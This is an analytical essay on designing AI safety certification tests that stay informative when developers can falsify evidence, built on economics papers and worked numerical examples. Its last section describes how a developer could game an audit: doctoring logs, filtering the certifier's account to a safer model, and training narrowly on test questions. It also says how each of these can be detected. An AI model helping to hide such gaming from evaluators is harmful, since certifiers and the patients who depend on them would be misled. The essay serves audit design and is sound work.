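This test can be run by randomly assigning each system to one of two pass/fail exams, as Perez-Richet and Skreta suggested in 2018. Two thirds of systems take the accurate exam. The rest take an easier one, which all safe systems and 3/7 of unsafe ones pass. The user sees which exam a system took, and if she learns of any falsification, she ignores passes from the easy exam. An AI certifier would have to keep the assignment secret until the developer had committed to its actions, because a developer that knew the assignment could falsify only for the accurate exam.

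Making a third of the audit worse on purpose improves it because the easy exam gives the developer something to lose. Under the accurate test, an honest developer gets only its 30 safe systems approved. With the easy exam, it also gets 10 unsafe ones approved, but it loses those approvals if it cheats.

The bribe gets smaller when unsafe approvals do more harm. Suppose the user loses 10 instead of 1 by approving an unsafe system. She now rejects everything once the developer falsifies more than 3 of the 70 unsafe systems, so the test has much less falsification to deter. It needs to give the middle grade to a safe system only one time in 12, and to an unsafe one only one time in 280. The user's payoff is 0.275, which is 92% of the 0.30 she would get from an accurate test and an honest developer, compared with 67% when the stakes are equal. This share doesn't depend on how many systems are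 safe. It equals 1/(2 − *t*), the 2018 paper's formula for free falsification, where *t* is the lowest chance of safety at which the user would approve.

### The indifference equation

The three-grade test deters some levels of falsification more than necessary. A developer that falsifies 21 systems loses six approvals, when losing none would have been enough to deter it. The certifier can use up this slack by splitting the middle grade into many grades, some of which survive a little falsification and others a lot.

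We can label each passing grade by the share of safe systems among its holders when nobody falsifies. The user accepts grades labelled 50% or more if the developer is honest. If the developer falsifies at level *f*, she accepts only grades labelled at least

3(1 − *f*) / (6 − 10*f*).

This is 60% at *f* = 0.2, 70% at *f* = 0.3 and 100% at *f* = 3/7. The bar depends on the falsification level and the user's stakes and prior, but not on the test, so the certifier knows in advance how much each level of falsification will raise it.

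Let *A* be the chance that a system that looks safe gets a grade the user still accepts at level *f*, and *B* the same chance for a system that looks unsafe. Both fall as *f* rises. When nobody cheats, *A* is 1 and *B* equals *b*, the share of unsafe systems that pass. The developer is indifferent across all levels if

(0.3 + 0.7*f*)*A* + 0.7(1 − *f*)*B* − 0.7*fc* = 0.3 + 0.7*b*

for every *f* from 0 to 3/7. The left side is its payoff from falsifying at level *f* and the right side is its payoff from honesty.

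In this equation a small increase in falsification has two effects that cancel out. Each extra falsified system has its chance of approval raised from *B* to *A*, at a cost of *c*. Meanwhile the lowest grade that the user had been accepting drops out, and everything that holds it loses approval. At the moment a grade drops out, half of its holders are safe, and this second condition ties the fall in *B* to the fall in *A*. Solving the two together gives

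*A* − *B* = *c* + (1 − *b* − *c*)(1 − *f*)^(2/3).

Only *b* is left to find. At *f* = 3/7 the user accepts nothing but the top grade, which no unsafe-looking system can get, so *B* = 0. The indifference equation then gives *A* = 0.5 + 7*b*/6 + *c*/2, and the solution above gives *A* = *c* + 0.689(1 − *b* − *c*). Setting these equal yields

*b* = 0.102(1 − *c*).

When falsification is free, about 10% of unsafe systems pass and the user's payoff, 0.3 − 0.7*b*, is about 0.229. When falsification costs 0.5, about 5% pass and her payoff is about 0.264. The general closed form in the 2022 article gives the same values.

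With free falsification, the best test distributes 100 honest systems like this:

| Label of the grade | Safe systems | Unsafe systems |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (top grade) | 18.6 | 0 |
| 70% to just under 100% | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| 60% to 70% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 50% to 60% | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| 0% (fail) | 0 | 62.9 |

The best test has one failing grade, which only unsafe systems get, and a continuum of passing grades. The passing grades below the top one bunch up just above the approval threshold. Small amounts of falsification are the most tempting to a developer that doesn't want to lose much, and they are enough to push these low passing grades below the threshold.

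### Why the equation has to hold at every level

Perez-Richet and Skreta prove in Theorem 2 that exactly one test with a single failing grade satisfies the indifference equation, and that no test is better for the user. The result holds for any stakes and any prior at which she would reject everything without a test, as long as falsification costs less than approval is worth and developers falsify only upwards.

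The short proof uses two simplifications. First, as in the hidden case, the certifier needs to consider only tests that nobody wants to falsify. Second, failing safe systems doesn't help, so we can assume that any alternative to the best test passes all of them. To be better for the user, the alternative must then pass fewer unsafe systems.

The argument uses a hypothetical stricter user, who wants an average gain of at least *x* from the systems she approves. At *x* = 0 she is the actual user, and the rival test is worth more to her. At *x* = 1 both tests are worth nothing to her, because no system brings a gain above 1. So there is a smallest *x* at which the two tests are worth the same to her. The developer could falsify just enough to make a grade with that average gain the lowest acceptable one. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the developer would then do at least as well under the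 rival as under the best test, where it would do exactly as well as by being honest. But an honest developer does worse under the rival than under the best test, because the rival passes fewer unsafe systems, so the developer would cheat under the rival.

The best test leaves the developer indifferent between honesty and every level of falsification. If the developer strictly preferred honesty to some level of falsification, the certifier could make the test more informative and still keep the developer honest.

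The next table compares the three tests when falsification is free. It shows how many approvals the developer gets per 100 systems, and the last column shows the user's net gain under the best test.

| Unsafe systems falsified | Approvals, accurate test | Approvals, three grades | Approvals, best test | User's gain, best test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | 37.1 | 22.9 |
| 14 | 44 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 11.2 |
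| 21 | 51 | 34 | 37.1 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 60 | 40 | 37.1 | 0 |

### How much the user gets

The best test always gives the user at least half of what she would get from an accurate test and an honest developer, even if falsification is free. In the example she gets 76%. In the supplement, Perez-Richet and Skreta show that this guarantee can't be raised, because the share falls towards one half in a sequence of cases where safe systems become very rare and the user needs hardly any assurance before she approves. Anyone would want a regulator to require far more assurance before approving dangerous AI, so the guarantee is very pessimistic for high-stakes systems.

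The simple three-grade test provides most of this benefit. A numerical analysis by Perez-Richet and Skreta found that it delivers at least about 80% of what the best test does, and in the example it delivers 87%. A real certifier is unlikely to want a continuum of grades anyway. The 2018 paper describes a version with grades A to D, in which A, B and C all lead to approval if the developer is honest. If the developer falsifies moderately, a C no longer leads to approval, and if it falsifies more heavily, neither does a B.

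The chatbot benchmark AILuminate already has five grades. They would deter gaming in this way only if buyers normally accepted more than one grade but stopped accepting the lowest of those when they learned that a developer had gamed the prompts. A certifier could also do this for buyers by publishing the falsification level next to the grade or by lowering the grade.

Detection helps the developer too. The table shows payoffs per system under the best test for each case.

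| Cost of falsification | User, hidden | User, detected | Developer, hidden | Developer, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.229 | 0 | 0.371 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.336 |
| 0.9 | 0.270 | 0.293 | 0.270 | 0.307 |

When falsification can be detected, the best test approves every safe system and nobody spends anything on falsification, so neither money nor information is wasted. The developer and the certifier both gain most when falsification is cheap. A developer that resists giving auditors the access they need to detect falsification is therefore acting against its own interest, at least if the certifier would switch to a test like this one once auditors had that access. If the certifier would keep its current test, the developer may well have reason to resist.

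Raising the cost of falsification has a simpler effect here than when falsification is hidden. It always helps the user and hurts the developer, because the certifier needs to let fewer unsafe systems through.

### Indifferent is not the same as honest

The last column of the earlier table shows the main weakness of the best test. The developer gets 37.1 approvals whatever it does, so it has no incentive to choose the row that is best for the user, whose gain ranges from 22.9 to 0. The theory assumes that the developer is honest when it has nothing to gain from falsifying.

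In 2018, Perez-Richet and Skreta offered a reason for this when falsification is free. A developer might slightly dislike cheating and so avoid it when there is nothing to gain. That may be true of many companies, but audits exist partly because some companies have no such dislike.

The certifier can make the developer strictly prefer honesty with little loss to the user. It designs the test for a falsification cost 0.05 lower than the true one. Each falsified system then leaves the developer 0.05 worse off, and the user loses less than 0.004 of her payoff. This works even when falsification is free, if the certifier designs the test as if each falsified system earned the developer a bonus of 0.05.

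Overestimating the cost of falsification is much worse than underestimating it. If the certifier designs the test for a cost 0.05 above the true one, the developer gains 0.05 from each system it falsifies. It therefore falsifies as many as it can, 30 of the 70, and the user's payoff is 0. The same asymmetry appeared under hidden falsification, and the remedy is again to assume a low cost.

### When detection sometimes fails

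Perez-Richet and Skreta assume perfect detection. They expect devaluation to keep working when detection is imperfect, but they don't model that case. The running example suggests they are right, provided the certifier leaves a margin.

Let falsification be free, and let the user learn the exact falsification level with probability 0.9. Otherwise she learns nothing and assumes that the developer was honest. The exactly optimal test now fails, because it made the developer indifferent when detection was certain, and any chance of escaping detection tips the balance towards cheating. But the certifier can restore honesty by designing the test as if each falsified system earned the developer a bonus of about 0.1. The user's payoff is then 0.222, barely below the 0.229 of perfect detection. With a detection probability of 0.7, the same method still gives her 0.203. (These figures take the form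 of the best test as given, so a test built for imperfect detection might do better.)

How well anyone can detect falsification of real AI models is a question for experiments. But even with better detection tools, it would be unclear what it means for a user to know a falsification level, because the level is a policy that covers many systems. A car maker that certifies dozens of models a year has such a policy, but an AI company that releases three frontier models a year hardly has one that outsiders could measure. For a single system, where the level is only a probability, Perez-Richet and Skreta point out that users might infer it from something visible, such as how much the developer has invested in cheating, or hear about it from a whistleblower. That is possible, but a whistleblower will usually tell a buyer about a particular model, not a probability.

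With many systems, the user may not need a detection tool, since the grades can reveal the falsification. Under the best test, an honest developer with 100 systems gets about 63 fails. If it falsifies 21 of them, it gets only 44. The user can infer the falsification level from the number of fails. The 2018 paper shows that this keeps the best test optimal when a developer submits a very large number of systems at once. It also sketches a version in which the developer fixes its falsification level at the start and has one system tested per period, and users gradually learn the level from the public record.

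Counting grades detects falsification only if the user knows what an honest developer's grades would look like. Suppose the certifier builds the test for a 30% share of safe systems, but a developer with 100 systems has only 25 safe ones. It can falsify the results for 5 of its 75 unsafe systems and produce the same grades as an honest developer with 30 safe ones. The harm is small if the certifier's estimate is close, but the estimate probably won't be close for a new kind of AI system that has no safety record yet.

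Pooling several developers under one certificate creates another problem. If users react only to the overall level of cheating, each developer bears only part of the devaluation it causes. The deterrent then weakens as the number of developers grows, and the certifier has to adjust the test to compensate. The certifier would do better to publish falsification levels by company.

Developers could also reverse the meaning of the grades. A developer could make all of its safe systems look unsafe and 4/7 of its unsafe ones look safe. A user who saw this would approve systems that fail and reject those that pass, and when falsification is free, the developer would get more approvals than by being honest. Perez-Richet and Skreta show that the best test withstands this strategy if making safe systems look unsafe costs enough. The strategy seems unlikely in AI, where a company would have to present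 its best models as dangerous and hope that buyers treat a failing grade as a sign of safety.

### Rejecting everything once falsification is found

A user who can commit in advance has a much simpler option. She announces that she will reject all of a developer's systems if she finds any falsification, and the certifier uses the accurate test. The developer then gains nothing from falsification, so it stays honest. The user gets her ideal payoff of 0.30, and the certifier needs no middle grades and passes no unsafe systems.

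The rule works only if the developer believes the user will follow it. Suppose she finds that the developer falsified 14 of its unsafe systems, so that 44 systems have passed and 30 of those are safe. She would gain 16 by approving them anyway, but her threat commits her to rejecting them. Perez-Richet and Skreta consider such a commitment "often problematic in practice", since employers, investors and consumers see the results first and decide afterwards. The devaluation test requires less resolve, because when the user rejects a middle grade, approving it would hurt her.

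A regulator might be able to do what a crowd of buyers can't, for example by issuing a licence under which any audit-specific filter voids approval. But legal rules usually require proof and allow exceptions. In 2018, Perez-Richet and Skreta proposed counting a threat that the regulator will only sometimes carry out as part of the expected cost of falsification. If this cost reaches the full value of approval, the accurate test is safe from cheating. If it is lower, the certifier still needs the extra grades.

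The rejection rule works even if a fair amount of cheating goes undetected. When falsification is free, a developer that falsifies all its unsafe systems gets 100 approvals if it escapes detection and none if it is caught, while an honest developer gets 30. Detection must therefore succeed at least 70% of the time to deter falsification. At a falsification cost of 0.5, 35% is enough. False alarms are a bigger concern, because an honest developer that is wrongly flagged loses all its approvals. If this happens to 5% of honest developers, the user's payoff falls to 0.285, which is still higher than under any test that relies on devaluation when falsification is free.

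For AI systems that need a licence, I think the rejection rule is better if a regulator can credibly adopt it. It is easier to explain, and nobody has to defend approving systems that are as likely to be unsafe as safe. When many separate buyers make the decision, nobody is in a position to threaten rejection, so graded certificates are better.

### From two states to a full scale

Indifference was the main result when this research first appeared. Perez-Richet and Skreta wrote in the abstract of their May 2018 working paper that their optimal test makes the manipulator indifferent "across all moderate levels of falsification". Moderate levels are those at which some grade still earns approval, up to 3/7 in the example. The October 2018 version had only two states, and its main case was falsification that is both detected and free. It discussed hidden falsification mostly to show why detection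 mattered.

The 2022 version makes hidden falsification on a full scale of safety, with its raised operational standard, the main case and moves detection to a later section. The indifferent test is still optimal, but the abstract no longer mentions indifference. The theorem numbers also changed, which can confuse anyone comparing the two versions. The indifferent test for free falsification was Theorem 1 in 2018 and is Theorem 2 in 2022, where Theorem 1 now concerns hidden falsification.

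The earlier result stands, but it doesn't extend to a full scale, where the argument for considering only tests that nobody falsifies fails. Perez-Richet and Skreta don't derive the best test for that case, but their Proposition 9 shows that a third grade improves on the best hidden-falsification test when falsification costs the developer little.

In the earlier example with states from −3 to 2, Proposition 9 applies when the cost scale γ is below 1.25. The test uses a probability *p* and grades systems by how they look:

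- A system at 2, the top of the scale, gets the middle grade with probability *p* and otherwise the top grade.
- A safe system below 2 gets the middle grade with probability *p* and otherwise fails.
- An unsafe system above about −2, the break-even state, gets the middle grade with a probability just below *p* and otherwise fails.
- Anything worse always fails.

Developers with safe systems falsify them to 2, because a system there is certain of approval. The certifier wants them to, as it did under the raised standard. It sets the probabilities so that the middle grade is worth exactly 0 to the user. If a developer now falsifies unsafe systems to 2 as well, those systems get the middle grade slightly more often than before, which pushes its worth below 0, and the user rejects it. This rejection depends on the tiny gap between the two probabilities, because without it, falsifying unsafe systems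 would leave the middle grade's worth unchanged.

The certifier picks the lowest *p* that makes the loss of the middle grade outweigh the developer's gain from cheating. At γ = 1 this is about 0.085. Every safe system gets approved, along with 8.5% of the unsafe systems above −2. The user's payoff rises from 0.306 under the best hidden-falsification test to 0.366, and the developer's from 0.16 to 0.25. When falsification is free, *p* is 1/3 and the user gets 0.267 instead of 0. (These are limits that the certifier can approach but not quite reach, since the gap has to stay above zero.)

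At the chosen *p*, the developer is indifferent only between falsifying safe systems alone and falsifying the best of the unsafe ones too, whereas with two states it was indifferent across a whole range of levels.

This test also requires the user to detect more. With two states, she needs to learn only one number, but here she has to know how the developer treats systems at each level of safety, because the test is designed to allow falsification from 1 to 2 but deter it from −1 to 2. A regulator couldn't combine this test with a rule of rejecting everything once falsification is detected, since under this test every developer with a safe system below the top of the scale falsifies.

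## Repeated tests by a certifier who cannot commit

The best one-off tests work only if the certifier announces a test, runs it once and keeps her word. Keeping her word is hard when the test requires her to fail systems she has just measured as safe, and a developer who expects her to pass them anyway will falsify. Refusing second attempts is also hard, because AI developers keep updating their systems and asking for new certificates.

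Economists often assume commitment because the theory is much harder without it. Doval and Skreta (2022), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, had to develop a new counterpart to the revelation principle for designers who can commit only to short-term rules. Cetemen and Dilmé study limited commitment in testing. Their certifier tests continuously, and at every moment she can approve the system, reject it or continue with any test she chooses.

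### A system on probation

The certifier is also the user here, so she decides herself whether to approve the system. The system is either safe or unsafe, and this doesn't change. Until she decides, the system is on probation, which costs her *k* per unit of time.

A test can produce a *pass* or a *fail*, and the certifier chooses the rate at which each arrives. A system can pass only if it looks safe and fail only if it looks unsafe. If nobody falsifies, both results are conclusive, so a pass leads to approval and a fail to rejection. At a pass rate of 2, a safe system waits half a unit of time on average for its pass. Until a result arrives, the certifier learns only from the fact that none has arrived yet.

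A developer can make an unsafe system look safe at a cost of *c* for each unit of time the deception lasts. The certifier doesn't see the deception. Safe systems look safe at no cost.

In the running example, 30% of systems are safe, and approval is worth 1 to the developer. Rejection is now worth −1, because Cetemen and Dilmé assume that it is worse than staying on probation, which is worth 0. Let *c* be 1.6, *k* be 0.1 and the discount rate be 1 for both sides. At that rate, a payoff one unit of time away is worth about 37% of the same payoff today. For an AI model that a successor will soon replace, a unit might be about a year.

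### The limit on how hard the certifier can test

Suppose an unsafe system is on probation and its developer expects a payoff of *V* if it stays honest. Falsifying for a short time d*t* costs it *c* d*t* and has two benefits:

- The system may pass. With a pass rate of *x*, this happens with probability *x* d*t* and raises the developer's payoff from *V* to 1.
- The system cannot fail. With a fail rate of *y*, honesty would have led to a fail with probability *y* d*t*, which would have lowered the payoff from *V* to −1.

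Dividing by d*t*, the developer stays honest if

*x*(1 − *V*) + *y*(*V* + 1) ≤ *c*.

In general, the value of approval replaces the 1 in the first bracket, and the loss from rejection replaces the 1 in the second.

Cetemen and Dilmé call this an information budget. The certifier stays within it if (1 − *V*) × pass rate + (*V* + 1) × fail rate is at most *c*. If she exceeds it, the developer falsifies, safe and unsafe systems produce the same results, and she learns nothing. So beyond a certain point, more intensive testing gives her less information.

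If *V* = −0.44, each unit of pass rate uses 1.44 of the certifier's budget and each unit of fail rate uses 0.56. With a budget of 1.6, the certifier can look only for passes at a rate of 1.11, only for fails at a rate of 2.88, or for both at a rate of 0.8 each. The balanced test gives *V* = −0.44 because an unsafe system that faces a fail rate of 0.8 until it fails has a discounted payoff of −0.8/1.8.

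The balanced rate is always *c* divided by the gap between the developer's payoffs from approval and rejection, here 1.6/2. Doubling the cost of falsification therefore lets the certifier test twice as fast, while doubling the payoff gap forces her to test half as fast. This is awkward for AI because a company would go furthest to cheat for the certificates that matter most to it.

How hard the certifier can search for passes or failures without provoking deception depends on which outcome the developer expects. If the developer expects rejection soon, it has little left to lose from a fail, so the certifier can search hard for failures. If it expects approval soon, a pass adds little, so she can search harder for passes.

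### When to look for passes and when for fails

Cetemen and Dilmé prove that there is only one equilibrium of the kind they study, in which the test depends on nothing but the certifier's current belief. In it, she almost always looks for one kind of result at a time. Their formulas give these values for the example:

| Chance that the system is safe | Payoff an unsafe developer expects | Highest rate, passes only | Highest rate, fails only | What the certifier does |
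|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | −1 | – | – | Rejects at once |
| Just above 10% | −0.65 | 0.97 | 4.58 | Looks for fails |
| 19% | −0.44 | 1.11 | 2.88 | Looks for both, at 0.8 each |
| 30% | −0.27 | 1.26 | 2.19 | Looks for passes |
| Just below 66% | −0.09 | 1.47 | 1.76 | Looks for passes |
| Above 66% | 1 | – | – | Approves at once |

The certifier could find fails faster than passes in every row, but in this example a pass is worth eleven times as much to her as a fail. Either result spares her further probation, but a pass also brings forward an approval that benefits her. Fails are the better target only when unsafe systems are so common that she can find fails more than eleven times as often as passes. The two targets are equally good when 19% of systems are safe, because fails would then arrive at a rate of 0.81 × 2.88 = 2.33 and passes at 0.19 × 1.11 = 0.21.

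Suppose 100 systems arrive, 30 of them safe. The certifier begins by looking only for passes, at an initial rate of 1.26. The longer a system goes without passing, the less likely she thinks it is to be safe, because a safe one might have passed by now. She also tests more slowly over time, because the developer of an unsafe system has worsening prospects and finds a pass more tempting. After half a unit of time, about 13 of the 30 safe systems have passed, and the share of safe systems among the rest has fallen to 19%. From then on, she looks for both passes and failures at a rate of 0.8, and waits until each system passes or fails. The lack of a result no longer changes her estimate, since safe and unsafe systems are equally likely to go without one.

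So nobody falsifies, and the certifier eventually approves all 30 safe systems and rejects all 70 unsafe ones. She makes no wrong decisions because she never rejects a system while searching for passes or approves one while searching for fails. If she were close to rejecting a system, an unsafe developer would have almost nothing left to lose, and she would do better to switch to an intensive search for fails. If she were close to approving it, she would do better to switch to searching for passes. Cetemen and Dilmé find that without the threat of manipulation, a certifier with a fixed testing capacity might reject a safe system that hadn't passed in time. The threat of cheating can thus make her final decisions more accurate, although she tests less intensively.

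### When testing is not worth starting

The certifier has most to gain from testing at a belief of 50%, where approving and rejecting are both worth 0 to her. The balanced test runs at *c*/2 and half the systems are safe at that belief, so passes arrive at a rate of *c*/4. Each pass brings her 1, so probation is worth its cost only if *c*/4 is greater than *k*.

At *k* = 0.1, the certifier runs tests only if falsification costs the developer more than 0.4 per unit of time. Below that, she decides at once from what she already believes, and in the running example she rejects everything. The accurate one-off test was worthless at low falsification costs because unsafe systems passed it, whereas here the only tests that deter cheating are too slow to justify their cost.

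The same costs determine which searches she uses. At *k* = 0.1, if *c* is between 0.4 and 1.2, she searches only for passes before she reaches the balanced test. If *c* is above 1.2, she uses both searches, as in the table. If probation costs at least 0.5 and *c* is more than four times that, she searches only for fails, because waiting for a pass is too costly.

Cetemen and Dilmé show that the certifier looks only for passes if she is sufficiently impatient, and only for fails if the developer is sufficiently patient. A patient developer minds a distant rejection almost as much as an immediate one, so failing today makes it little worse off. But neither side's patience affects whether probation is ever worth starting.

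### Who waits

No system receives a wrong decision after probation begins, so the only burden is delay. At a starting belief of 30%, a safe system waits 1.06 units of time on average and an unsafe one waits 1.75, because only safe systems can get a result in the first phase. When the certifier starts with fails, safe systems wait longer.

The delay reduces the value of approval for the developer of a safe system from 1 to about 0.51. It deters cheating by making a pass less valuable, as random failures did in the best one-off test under hidden falsification.

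The certifier's own payoff is 0.088 per system, compared with 0.30 if she could identify safe systems immediately and without loss. Late approvals of safe systems add 0.154 to her payoff, and probation subtracts 0.066.

The certifier can't improve on this policy by adding errors to the test. Cetemen and Dilmé prove this for errors that pass some systems that look unsafe or fail some that look safe. Giving every system the same chance of a random pass doesn't make honesty more attractive, and it replaces useful testing with blind approval. In the one-off test under detected falsification, by contrast, passing some unsafe systems gave the developer something to lose if it cheated. The proof covers only errors that the certifier adds on purpose, so it doesn't show how well the policy works if the test makes mistakes she can't avoid, as every current AI test does.

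Systems on probation may also be in limited use. If safe ones do some good during that time, delaying their approval does less damage, so the certifier has less reason to look only for passes. If unsafe ones do harm, she has more reason to look for fails. Both conditions would probably hold when a company releases an AI model to a few customers while testing continues, so its certifier should lean towards looking for fails.

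### What a binding promise would add

A certifier might instead be able to commit to a whole testing policy in advance. Cetemen and Dilmé show that in this case, if she tests at all, an optimal policy keeps the same test throughout probation.

In the running example, the certifier's best promise is to look only for passes, at a constant rate of 1.6, and never to reject anyone. An unsafe system then stays on probation for ever, which is worth 0 to its developer instead of −0.27. The developer therefore gains less from a pass, so the certifier can search faster without tempting the developer to cheat. Her payoff rises from 0.088 to 0.103.

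After 0.8 units of time without a pass, the chance that a system is safe has dropped to 10%, the point at which a certifier without commitment would reject it. To keep her promise, the certifier must go on paying for tests of systems that are almost certainly unsafe. If the developer expects her to give up and reject them, *V* falls below 0, and a pass rate of 1.6 makes cheating worthwhile.

When probation costs more, the best promise may be just as hard to keep, but for the opposite reason. At *k* = 0.25, a certifier who cannot commit starts probation only if a system's chance of being safe is between 31% and 58%, so at 30% she rejects every system. If she can commit and can run each search at a rate of up to 4, testing at 30% is barely worthwhile, with a payoff of 0.005. She searches for fails at the maximum rate and for passes at a rate of only 0.44. After one unit of time without a result,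 a system is 94% likely to be safe, but she must still withhold approval until it passes.

A manager under pressure from a waiting customer would struggle to do that. A statute or a contract might hold her to it, but the modest gains in these examples suggest that testing may still be worthwhile for a certifier who can't make such promises.

The certifier in this theory cannot commit to future tests, but she must approve after a pass and reject after a fail. If she were free to ignore the result, the same policy would still be an equilibrium for some parameters. For other parameters, she and the developer would have to randomise, as the user and the developer did under the accurate one-off test.

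### More audits, less honest auditors

So far, more frequent testing has been a problem only because of how the developer responds, but the auditor may respond too. *Frequent Audits and Honest Audits* (Bizzotto and De Chiara, 2022) studies a regulator that hires an auditor to inspect a firm, where the auditor and the firm can agree to hide violations. To get an honest audit, the regulator must pay the auditor enough to resist such a deal, and more frequent audits require larger incentives.

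A regulator therefore has to split its budget between auditing more often and keeping auditors honest. Bizzotto and De Chiara find that a regulator with more money should not always audit more often. It might do better, for example, to pay for fewer audits that it can trust. They also find that tolerating some collusion can encourage the firm to invest in compliance beforehand. A regulator with more freedom in designing the auditor's pay, they find, may be less willing to deter corruption.

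A rule that doubles the number of AI audits without changing how auditors are paid could therefore make each audit less reliable. The budget constraint in dynamic testing does not capture this effect, because it assumes that the tester reports what she finds.

### Systems that change after certification

Cetemen and Dilmé assume that the state never changes, so a single pass settles the question permanently. An AI company can change its model the week after certification, and the pass then applies to a system that customers no longer use.

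In *When to Request Evidence?*, Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez (2026) study a two-period setting in which the state can change between periods but usually stays the same. The decision-maker needs to know the second-period state, and she decides in advance when to request a test. The agent can withhold a result but can't falsify one.

Suppose a system keeps its state with probability 0.9, and the certifier has a result from the first period. If she relies on it, she is wrong 10% of the time, whether the result was good or bad. With an honest developer, a retest is therefore equally useful after either result, and she should request it after both or after neither. (This leaves aside the chance that new evidence turns up without a test.)

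A self-interested developer can run tests that nobody requested and disclose only the good results. The certifier can't tell a test that the developer never ran from one that it hid. Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez show that, where this temptation upsets the honest schedule, the certifier tends to request retests after results that favour the developer under the best schedule. After a good result, only a bad one could change the certifier's decision, and the developer won't volunteer it. If testing costs the developer nothing, a certifier who doesn't request a retest must also ignore any result the developer sends in that period.

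Espitia and Muñoz-Rodríguez's main example is the US waiting list for liver transplants, where sicker patients get priority. Transplant centres must update the scores of the sickest patients every seven days and those of others every month, every three months or every year. They may also update sooner. According to a study the paper cites, centres promptly report changes that raise a patient's priority but wait until the deadline to report changes that lower it.

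The equivalent for AI would be to retest the systems with the best certificates most often. A developer with a poor grade will ask for a new test as soon as it has a better model, but a developer with an excellent grade has no reason to report that an update made its chatbot less careful.

The limit on testing intensity should still apply between updates, while the system stays the same. But probation may take longer than that. In the running example, a safe system waits about one unit of time for a decision, and if that unit is a year, the developer may have replaced the system several times by then. A certifier who restarts probation with every update might never finish. She could let a result count towards the next version, but then she needs to know how much an update usually changes the system, and neither theory covers what she should do when the developer can also falsify the evidence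 about those changes.

Another difficulty is that conclusive passes are hard to get for AI systems. One detailed answer about how to build a weapon may be enough to fail a chatbot, but no single answer proves that it is safe. Many AI safety tests therefore look only for failures and end in approval if the examiners find none in the time allowed. Cetemen and Dilmé rule out this pattern when conclusive passes are available. When they aren't, the same constraint still limits the search, most tightly at the end. An unsafe developer has the most to lose from a fail when it is about to be approved, so in the example the certifier can then search at a rate of at most 0.8, compared with 4.58 when the developer is close to rejection. If she searches harder in the final days, the developer gains by falsifying just for those days. An announced end date makes that easy to plan, so an examiner limited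 to searching for failures has good reason to keep the date secret.

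## Manipulating the test compared with changing the model

So far, a developer with an unsafe system could either falsify or stay honest and hope to pass, but it could not make the system safe. Real developers can, and many people support audits mainly because they expect audits to push developers to do so. This changes what a good test looks like, because a test that deters cheating may still give developers little reason to improve their systems.

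### Four ways to get a better grade

Suppose a company sells a chatbot that answers patients' questions about medicines, and 1 in 100 of its answers recommends a dangerous dose. A hospital would accept 1 in 1,000. The certifier asks the chatbot 1,000 questions and passes it if at most one answer is dangerous. As it stands, the chatbot would give about ten dangerous answers. In this example, the state is the rate of dangerous answers to the questions patients actually ask.

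The company can alter the reported result. If it runs the test itself, it can delete nine of the ten dangerous answers before it sends the log to the certifier.

A developer can falsify the evidence a test relies on. For example, a filter can recognise the certifier's account and send its questions to a more cautious model. The log accurately records that model's answers, but patients never talk to that model.

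If the company gets hold of the 1,000 test questions, it can train the chatbot on the right answers to just those questions. Patients do get this model, but they rarely ask those exact questions, so they still get a dangerous answer about 1 time in 100.

Or it can make the system safer, for example by checking every dose the chatbot recommends against a medical reference, for every user.

| What the company does | What changes | Does it last into deployment? | Evidence that tells it apart |
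|---|---|---|---|
| Alters the reported result | Only the record | No | The certifier repeats the test and gets about ten dangerous answers |
| Falsifies what the test reads | The system that answers the certifier | No | The same questions get worse answers from an ordinary patient's account |
| Trains narrowly for the test items | The model, on those questions | Yes, but only for those questions | Every account gets good answers to the old questions and worse ones to new questions |
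| Makes the system safer | The model, on all questions | Yes | New questions and real conversations show the same low rate |

Repeating the test exposes a doctored log but not a filter. Checking that patients get the same model as the certifier exposes the filter. That check misses narrow training, because the company did deploy the trained model. New questions expose narrow training, and the certifier doesn't need many. A chatbot whose true rate of dangerous answers is 1 in 100 has only about 1 chance in 2,000 of giving at most one dangerous answer to 1,000 new questions.

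Perez-Richet and Skreta model manipulation of a test's inputs, and they count teaching to the test as falsification. They distinguish their work from models in which the interested party manipulates the test's outputs.

For the certifier, the cost of falsification, *c*, is the cost of the cheapest of these deceptions. Suppose the filter costs 0.5 of the value of approval, mostly because of the risk of a fine, but narrow training costs only 0.1. In the running example, where 30% of systems are safe, the best test under hidden falsification then passes one safe-looking system in ten instead of one in two, and the user's payoff falls from 0.15 to 0.03. If withholding the questions makes narrow training impractical, *c* returns to 0.5.

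### Safety training that works only on test-like prompts

The hardest case to classify can arise without leaked questions or bad intentions. Suppose the company trains the chatbot on thousands of dosing questions written in the same textbook style as the certifier's. The chatbot now answers textbook-style questions safely, including ones that weren't in its training data. But most patients don't write that way, and the chatbot is still as dangerous as before when a parent asks whether she can "top up" the fever medicine.

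If a fifth of patients' questions resemble the test, and training lowers the chatbot's rate of dangerous answers from 10 per 1,000 to 1 per 1,000 on those questions only, its overall rate falls to 8.2 per 1,000. The test shows a fall to 1. The training therefore prevented 1.8 dangerous answers per 1,000, and the test overstates the improvement by 7.2. Measuring the real improvement and the overstatement separately seems more useful than arguing about whether the training as a whole was honest.

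The company's intentions affect whether it can be penalized, but the hospital gets the same chatbot either way. A regulator can fine a company for a secret filter, but can hardly fine it for choosing textbook questions in good faith. In the second case, the company pays only for the training that produced the apparent improvement, so a large fine for falsification does little to deter the practice.

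To check whether the training was too narrow, the certifier can rewrite its questions in patients' language, or use real messages with the names removed, and measure how the rate of dangerous answers changes as the wording moves away from the test's. If the rate rises steeply, the training was narrow. New questions in the test's style won't reveal this, and neither will comparing the model the certifier tested with the one patients use. Training records may show whether the company chose the narrow data on purpose.

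Drawing the test from real messages also changes the developer's incentive, because training the chatbot to pass largely means training it to answer patients well. The test will never match real use perfectly, since patients may ask about new medicines or use the chatbot differently after the audit.

### How much a test can reward a repair

The following calculation is the author's own. It adds the option of repairing an unsafe system to the two-state example with hidden falsification, where a safe system passes with probability *a* and an unsafe one with probability *b*. As before, a test deters falsification only if *a* − *b* is at most *c*. Repairing an unsafe system also raises its chance of passing from *b* to *a*, so the repair is worth *a* − *b* to the developer.

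Under a falsification-proof test, the extra reward for having a safe system can't exceed the cost of falsifying the result, so a developer won't make a repair that costs more than falsifying.

This limit also applies to a test that tolerates some falsification. A developer with an unsafe system can always make it look safe and get *a* − *c*, so a safe system can be worth at most *c* more to the developer than an unsafe one.

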